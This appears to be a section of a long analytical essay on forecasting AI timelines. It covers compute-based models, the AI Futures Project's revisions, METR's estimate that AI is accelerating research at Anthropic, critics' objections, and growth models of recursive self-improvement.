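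She then projected how fast computers would get cheaper, company spending would grow and algorithms would improve. Together these determine *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Her median estimate for when somebody could afford a large enough training run was 2050.

The childhood and evolution comparisons differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Their dates are 34 years apart if effective compute grows tenfold every two years, and 17 years apart if it grows tenfold every year. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra had to set by judgement.

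Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Similar comparisons had failed before. The roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Karnofsky defended Cotra's report as a way to put bounds on the date without pinpointing it, which is about as much as such broad comparisons can support.

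Later evidence suggests the dates in this family of models were too late. Davidson built a successor that also accounted for AI speeding up research, and with his original settings it gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group thinks the general method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people were predicting at the time. That is a little generous, since Moravec's first date passed without AGI and the later ones haven't arrived yet. But the method drew attention to computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal.

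### A model in three stages

The AI Futures Project, which includes several of the people behind *AI 2027*, released a three-stage model in December 2025. It uses test results, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute AI needs.

The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. The authors start from METR's time horizons and guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They then adjust the trend for three possibilities: growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI may speed up the research that improves it, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

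The second stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. This also requires *research taste*, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, and long if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the research.

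In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that stalls until the company gets more computing power. Whether automated research would lead to superintelligence is a separate question.

The authors write that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". A reader could sort the main ones like this:

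| Input | Measured or judged |
| --- | --- |
| Current time horizon and its doubling time | Measured, with wide error |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Measured for the past, judged for the future |
| Time horizon that counts as an automated coder | Judged |
| Whether each doubling comes more easily | Mostly judged |
| How much AI speeds up research today | Measured in part, and disputed |
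| AI's research taste and how fast it improves | Mostly judged |

To allow for uncertainty, the forecasters run the model many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. They then adjust the results using their own judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but his own forecast was mid-2032 because he expected mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model, which gave a later date. Anyone who quotes "the model's forecast" should check whether the number came directly from the simulations or includes a forecaster's adjustments.

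### Four revisions in nineteen months

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its earlier model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone much like the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030. The group's new model, released in December 2025, gave 2032. The group attributes most of the shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and says these changes affected its views more than any new evidence did. The same people, working from similar data, produced two versions of a model whose medians were years apart.

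The next revisions made the dates earlier again. These are the two authors' medians for the automated coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the April 2026 revision | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April. Because of METR's newer tasks and newly tested models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of how capable an automated coder must be. He had required it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward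 by about six months. The group's comparison of events with *AI 2027*, which had put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, also pointed to 2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less happy with time horizons as a starting point, because it is so hard to say how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers as alternatives.

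A different growth rate can change the projected date substantially. In December 2025, the group estimated that the leading companies' revenue was $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the annual growth rate in early 2026 at eightfold. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion almost two years sooner.

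With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the settings for each method without seeing the other results. The authors still disagreed about how late the automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070. Both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

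### Changing one input at a time

The August update includes a simplified model with only three inputs, which makes it a good one to practise on. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, *A* the factor that would count as an automated coder, and *d* the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. The formula uses *u* − 1 because a factor of 1 means no speed-up. The wait in months is

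*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo used a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. With these values, the speed-up needs log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Input | Kokotajlo's value | Lower value | Higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up today | 2 | 1.04: April 2030 | 4: September 2027 |
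| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months: November 2027 | 8 months: June 2029 |
| Speed-up of an automated coder | 20 | 10: December 2027 | 32: September 2028 |

The current speed-up ranges from 1.04, the low end of an experiment by METR, to 4, from an April survey of Anthropic staff. The doubling time ranges from 3.5 months, also from staff surveys, to 8 months. The requirement ranges from 10 to 32, which comes from the full model. The 8 months and the 10 are only plausible alternatives. Varying the speed-up over its range moves the date by 31 months, varying the doubling time moves it by 19, and varying the requirement moves it by 9. If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, the date could be as early as February 2027 or as late as January 2033.

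The most important input is thus a fact about the present, which is measurable in principle but has become hard to measure. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thinks the new experiment understates the speed-up.

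Surveys may err the other way. In Anthropic's survey, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff always exaggerate *u* − 1 by the same factor, the survey overstates the current level but still gives the right doubling time. If they exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, both inputs are wrong and both errors make the date too early. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

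### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate based on much better access. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

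Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this conclusion. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

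METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025 and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

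Another possible cause is a change in how companies train AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But these models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further doubling since October 2025.

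An estimate this high surprised many forecasters. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, who models how AI affects AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because the companies had been describing something similar for months.

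### From a doubling to 2027

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published its fourth revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. A cause responsible for 80% of a doubling would have about the same effect if the causes multiply, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

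Kokotajlo and his co-authors changed their forecasts a lot. In August, he had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They all now thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They considered many kinds of evidence, but METR's report influenced them most.

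They estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's effect on software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
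| Simple model by Davidson, which assumes that AI can keep improving its own software without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from one company's staff or internal records, and several of the methods depend on METR's reading of that evidence. So although the dates are at most about a year and a half apart, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 1.7 is too high, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

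The earliest date needs the most care. It comes from keeping only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November and looking at when they produced a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because the speed-up in those runs grew more slowly than in a typical run that met the November condition. This filtering treats METR's rough estimate as if it were exact.

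A forecaster who believed the 4% should have some doubts about the estimate. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if AI's contribution was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. By Bayes's rule, the report raises the probability of a contribution of at least 1.7 from 4% to only 20%. Anyone who puts the probability much higher must think either that the report is stronger evidence than this or that the 4% was badly wrong. The authors mostly blame their model. They looked for the error in its inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion, so the runs that survive the filter may match November's figure for the wrong reasons.

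*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks people should have made a large part of it months earlier.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI would have to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the pace of progress to double, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for more uncertainty and uses a range of two to three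 times for the software speedup.

Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers become more productive, their speed-up has to be the square of the improvement in software, or between four and nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the speed-up may now have to be around ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported twelve times, which she thought fitted surprisingly well.

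Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that speed-ups as large as 12x are hard to believe. The 12x figure came from informal polls in which employees clicked an emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People may also answer differently when asked for a multiple rather than a percentage. Tadepalli bets that nobody who reported being 12 times as productive would have said "1,100% more productive".

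He tests the claim by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up the best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2.

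Those answers imply a much smaller speed-up. In the model that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Losing 30% of the computing power reduces progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former rate. Labour has to become about 1.3 times as productive to make up for that. Tadepalli calculates that such a gain would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

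This question is better than the emoji poll's because it makes people think about a trade-off. It still doesn't settle how much AI helps at Anthropic, because the respondents worked for a different company and compared the best current AI with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was already useful to researchers, so their answers leave out whatever it contributed. That omission matters less for this dispute because METR's acceleration also dates from late 2025, around when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

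Other evidence points to a larger speed-up. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the effect of AI coding agents from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. All the models he tried implied that the agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with him. His estimate is well above the 1.3 from OpenAI's survey but well below the ten required for Cotra's argument.

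### Who gets the credit for more experiments?

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would give a 1.24-fold speed-up overall with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this growth very likely happened, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should give them more computing power to test their ideas.

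Tadepalli (2026) calculates in a follow-up post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. With the exponents in the formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. He assumes that Anthropic could readily get the extra computing power. If chips were scarce or the company was slow to move them from other uses, AI would deserve more of the credit.

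A forecaster needs to separate the two contributions because they may not continue in the same way. Better AI might speed up researchers again next year without new chips, whereas running more experiments requires Anthropic to buy chips or take them from training and customers. The separation matters even if, as METR could reply, AI also caused the extra spending and the whole gain is therefore due to AI in a broader sense.

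The next table shows how the speed-up due to AI depends on both disputed numbers, using the same multiplication that turns 80% of a doubling into about 1.7.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share 80% | AI's share 44% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.62 |

Reducing AI's share to 44% while keeping the doubling lowers the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.36, just above the top of the range Greenblatt expected for the year. The forecast for 2027 then loses much of its support, even if METR measured the acceleration correctly. Tadepalli's argument about experiments is plausible enough that 1.7 belongs in the upper part of a range rather than at its centre. Even so, a 1.36-fold speed-up would still be large, and it would probably grow as AI improved.

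Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, although its figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance determined who was ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may have much better models that it hasn't released.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. Cotra writes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. So readers can't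 check the 80%, one of the two numbers on which the 1.7 depends.

The benchmark trend is also hard to reproduce. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

An earlier report shows how much a reader can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher true figure plausible but a lower one more likely. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Someone who read only the public sentence might reasonably have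 put 1.5 into a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

When the evidence is secret, a reader has to judge the credibility of whoever drew the conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These disclosures are good reasons to take its judgement seriously, but they don't make an 80% guess any more precise.

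Full publication wouldn't end the disagreement, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A smaller disclosure, of how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown since October 2025, would let readers test Tadepalli's main objection themselves.

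## Testing the argument for runaway self-improvement

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with continuing acceleration, but also with a one-time increase in pace. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers turned that idea into an explicit argument in 2010.

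He wrote "AI" for AI at the human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. There will be AI before long, he argued, then AI+ soon after, then AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within years or decades, so someone could accept all of this and reject every forecast for 2027. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had refused to define the three levels in a talk. The published paper does define them, but it helps to split the argument further, because critics attack different parts of it:

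1. *AI will become as good at AI research as the best human researchers.* Marcus doubts that this is close. Thorstad grants something like it for the sake of argument.
2. *It will have the computing power, data and permission it needs to do that research.* Critics who expect bottlenecks reject this.
3. *Each gain in ability will make AI better at research by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next gain.* Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, denies that current AI meets this condition.
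4. *This will stay true through many rounds of improvement.* Thorstad's main objections are to this premise.
5. *AI that is far ahead of people at AI research will also get far ahead of them at nearly everything else.* Tadepalli points out that evidence about AI research doesn't support this.

### A number near one

Let *A* be the ability of AI and *R* the effort that goes into AI research. In the simplest model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

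*R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

Here *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate from the same effort, so a fixed-size research team makes slower and slower progress.

If AI does the research, however, *R* rises along with *A*. Suppose the two are proportional. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*), which rises over time if *a* is larger than *b* and falls if *b* is larger. In the table, *a* is 1 and *A* doubles ten times, which makes it about a thousand times as large.

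| *b* | Length of the tenth doubling | Length of all ten | Later growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.29 times the first | 5.8 times the first | Infinite after 7.7 times the first |
| 1 | Same as the first | 10 times the first | Steady exponential |
| 1.2 | 3.5 times the first | 20 times the first | Ever slower, but without a ceiling |

If the first doubling takes a year, the thousandfold gain takes about six years in the top row and twenty in the bottom one. So people who disagree only about whether *b* is slightly above or slightly below 1 can reach opposite conclusions about whether there will be an explosion.

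The length of the first doubling matters too. The research group Forethought argues in a report that soon after AI can do all AI research, people will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If the extra researchers shortened the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings would take only 20 months even with *b* at 1.2. A forecaster who doesn't think growth will accelerate could therefore still expect a thousandfold improvement in under two years.

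### The best recent estimates

When progress is steady, research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The ratio *a*/*b* then equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take *A* to be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which rises as training a model to a given level takes less computing power. They estimate that efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1.

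Neither rate is well known. The listed estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the ratio ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1. With *a* at 1, the first ten doublings together would take about three times as long as the first alone at the top of that range. At the bottom, the second doubling alone would take more than three times as long as the first.

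The simple model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to *A*, which is not yet true because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much each improvement in AI would have to add to research for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

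They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply speed by about four. This estimate is probably too high, because staff may exaggerate and because research also needs computing power. Giving labour a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, lowers the gain to about 5% a point.

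But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. The speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported went from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. If the models gained eight of the 16 points in that time, each of those points raised the speed-up by about 16%, just above the threshold. Whether AI passes the threshold in these staff surveys can therefore depend on the period. Two of the co-authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published in July, and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

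Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Given the 15% threshold, that implies a gain of only 1.5–3% per point, or a total speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. This is close to what Tadepalli inferred from OpenAI's survey and far below what Anthropic's staff reported. Naam and those who expect an explosion could therefore agree on the model and disagree only about how much AI helps researchers.

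Naam also argues that if companies can't keep tripling their research staff and computing power, they may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. That is plausible, but his claim that there were no signs of acceleration looks weaker after METR's report, which came out less than six weeks later. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

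### Thorstad's objections

Besides the low prior, Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that growth could continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same problem. They would also face bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth can't go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

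His last reason is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains.

Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers's argument can overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.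 He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done his work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the rate at which AI improves is the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each improvement takes. In the version that leads to an explosion, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom supports this by supposing that constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

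### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

Thorstad is right about the history, but the correction matters less than it seems to. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they grew about three-million-fold while the research effort needed grew 18-fold. With *a* at 1, that makes *b* about 0.2, compared with zero under Bostrom's assumption of constant effort. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, the first ten doublings together would have taken 2.0 times as long as the first alone with *b* at zero, and 2.3 times as long with *b* at 0.2.

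A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper made a similar point about economic models. These models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strongly diminishing returns, provided AI can replace most human labour and higher output pays for more AI. Another commenter replied that Thorstad's paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. The distinction is fair, but the mathematics of the feedback loop is much the same in both cases.

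Thorstad's point about slow gains in intelligence is therefore more important to his case than his point about harder ideas. If millions of times more transistors made computers only slightly more useful as researchers, the loop would fail however slowly ideas got harder. But with *b* at 0.2, a roughly thirtyfold increase in research effort over those fifty years would have been enough. That is much easier to believe than a 33-million-fold increase, although nobody knows how to measure research effort for the computers of 1972.

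The evidence from games is also weaker than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Calling the gains "linear" therefore doesn't settle the argument, though the growth in odds doesn't show that research ability grows exponentially too.

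For AI software, though, the best estimate of *a*/*b* is about 1, compared with about 5 for transistors. Thorstad's worry that ideas get harder to find therefore applies more strongly to AI software than to transistors, his own example.

Evidence from 2026, together with METR's findings, makes it hard to deny that the loop exists and that AI can help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

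It doesn't answer Thorstad, whose doubts are about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement. His objection to the Turing example also applies to Anthropic in 2026, because one fast year is only a short stretch of the curve and can't establish that growth will explode. By the same reasoning, sceptics can't rule out explosive growth just because the feedback loop is too weak today.

### What could hold the loop back

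Experiments are the most immediate bottleneck. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and research effort follows Greenblatt's formula, which gives computing power a weight of 0.45. If AI labour grows in proportion to *A* but the company gets no new chips, each doubling of *A* takes 1.37 times as long as the one before, and the first ten doublings together take 59 times as long as the first alone. Better algorithms might offset this by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but not if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the ones they plan to release.

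The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, more researchers add nothing once all the chips are busy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this assumption using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

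Large numbers of AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this duplication will increase as a company assigns more agents to a problem. Duplication makes *a* smaller in the growth model, and with *b* near 1 even a small reduction could stop the acceleration.

A company can buy more chips, but each one takes about three months to make. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) draws on experience shipping a device about as complicated as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after twenty minutes, and a cargo ship from China takes three weeks regardless of the customer's intelligence. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could remake the physical world within days, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion that takes several years or happens entirely in software.

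Data could also be scarce, and some researchers think that improvements in data account for most of what is counted as progress in algorithms. AI can help by designing practice tasks for other AI, which is easiest where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until it can't be improved much further. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

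Defenders reply that researchers can work around a shortage. A commenter on Harris's summary suggested that a company short of data could develop algorithms that need less of it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also include the money AI earns, which can pay for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

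That is a large condition, and the date depends heavily on how far the loop is above the threshold. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* warns that the explosion may take many decades if the loop is barely strong enough. In the growth model above, if *a* is 1, *b* is 0.98 and the first doubling takes one year, ability becomes infinite only after about 73 years.

Each round of self-improvement takes time, even when the feedback loop is strong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, which might be months for a better way of training models and decades for a new way of making chips. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into the time available. If each round doubled ability and took at least three months, growth could never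 exceed 16-fold a year. In the essay's most plausible scenario, growth speeds up as AI replaces people, settles at a fast exponential rate, and levels off as ability nears a ceiling.

A speed-up that levels off could still be dangerous, even though it would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

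### From AI research to everything else

Even if the loop works and a company builds a superhuman AI researcher, it may not soon have superintelligence, which also has to excel at law, surgery and diplomacy. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then slow because AI companies lack data from other fields. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds.

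Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could improve rapidly without the broad ones, because a company can score a training method within hours and its AI can try thousands of variations. But it may take years to learn whether a legal strategy or a cancer treatment worked.

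There are reasons to expect some spillover. To replace the best human researchers, AI needs research taste, so an AI that could replace them would have shown that it can learn at least one hard-to-score skill. Automated researchers might also discover how to make AI learn from a few examples, as people do, which would greatly reduce the data it needs in each new field. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that current AI is less useful because it lacks basic learning abilities.

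Even forecasters who take runaway self-improvement seriously allow for a long delay before superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasts, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence arriving within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years. AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find in the fastest simulations, but not in every simulation. So a forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2027 should give a separate, lower probability for superintelligence in the same year.

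### Observations that would separate the views

A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of an explosion, could change a sceptic's mind. The most direct test is whether algorithms improve ever faster at a company whose staff and computing power are not growing. If *b* is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 9 months. If *b* is 1.2, they take about 14 and 16. Current estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so nobody could reliably detect differences this small after one doubling.

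AI companies are unlikely to hold their staff and chips constant for a test, so outsiders would have to correct for growth in both. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. A company could also give some randomly chosen research teams a new model and leave the others with the old one. If the new model scored two points more on Epoch's index, the teams using it would have to do about a third more research than the others to meet the 15% threshold. This would be much better evidence than asking staff how much faster they think they work.

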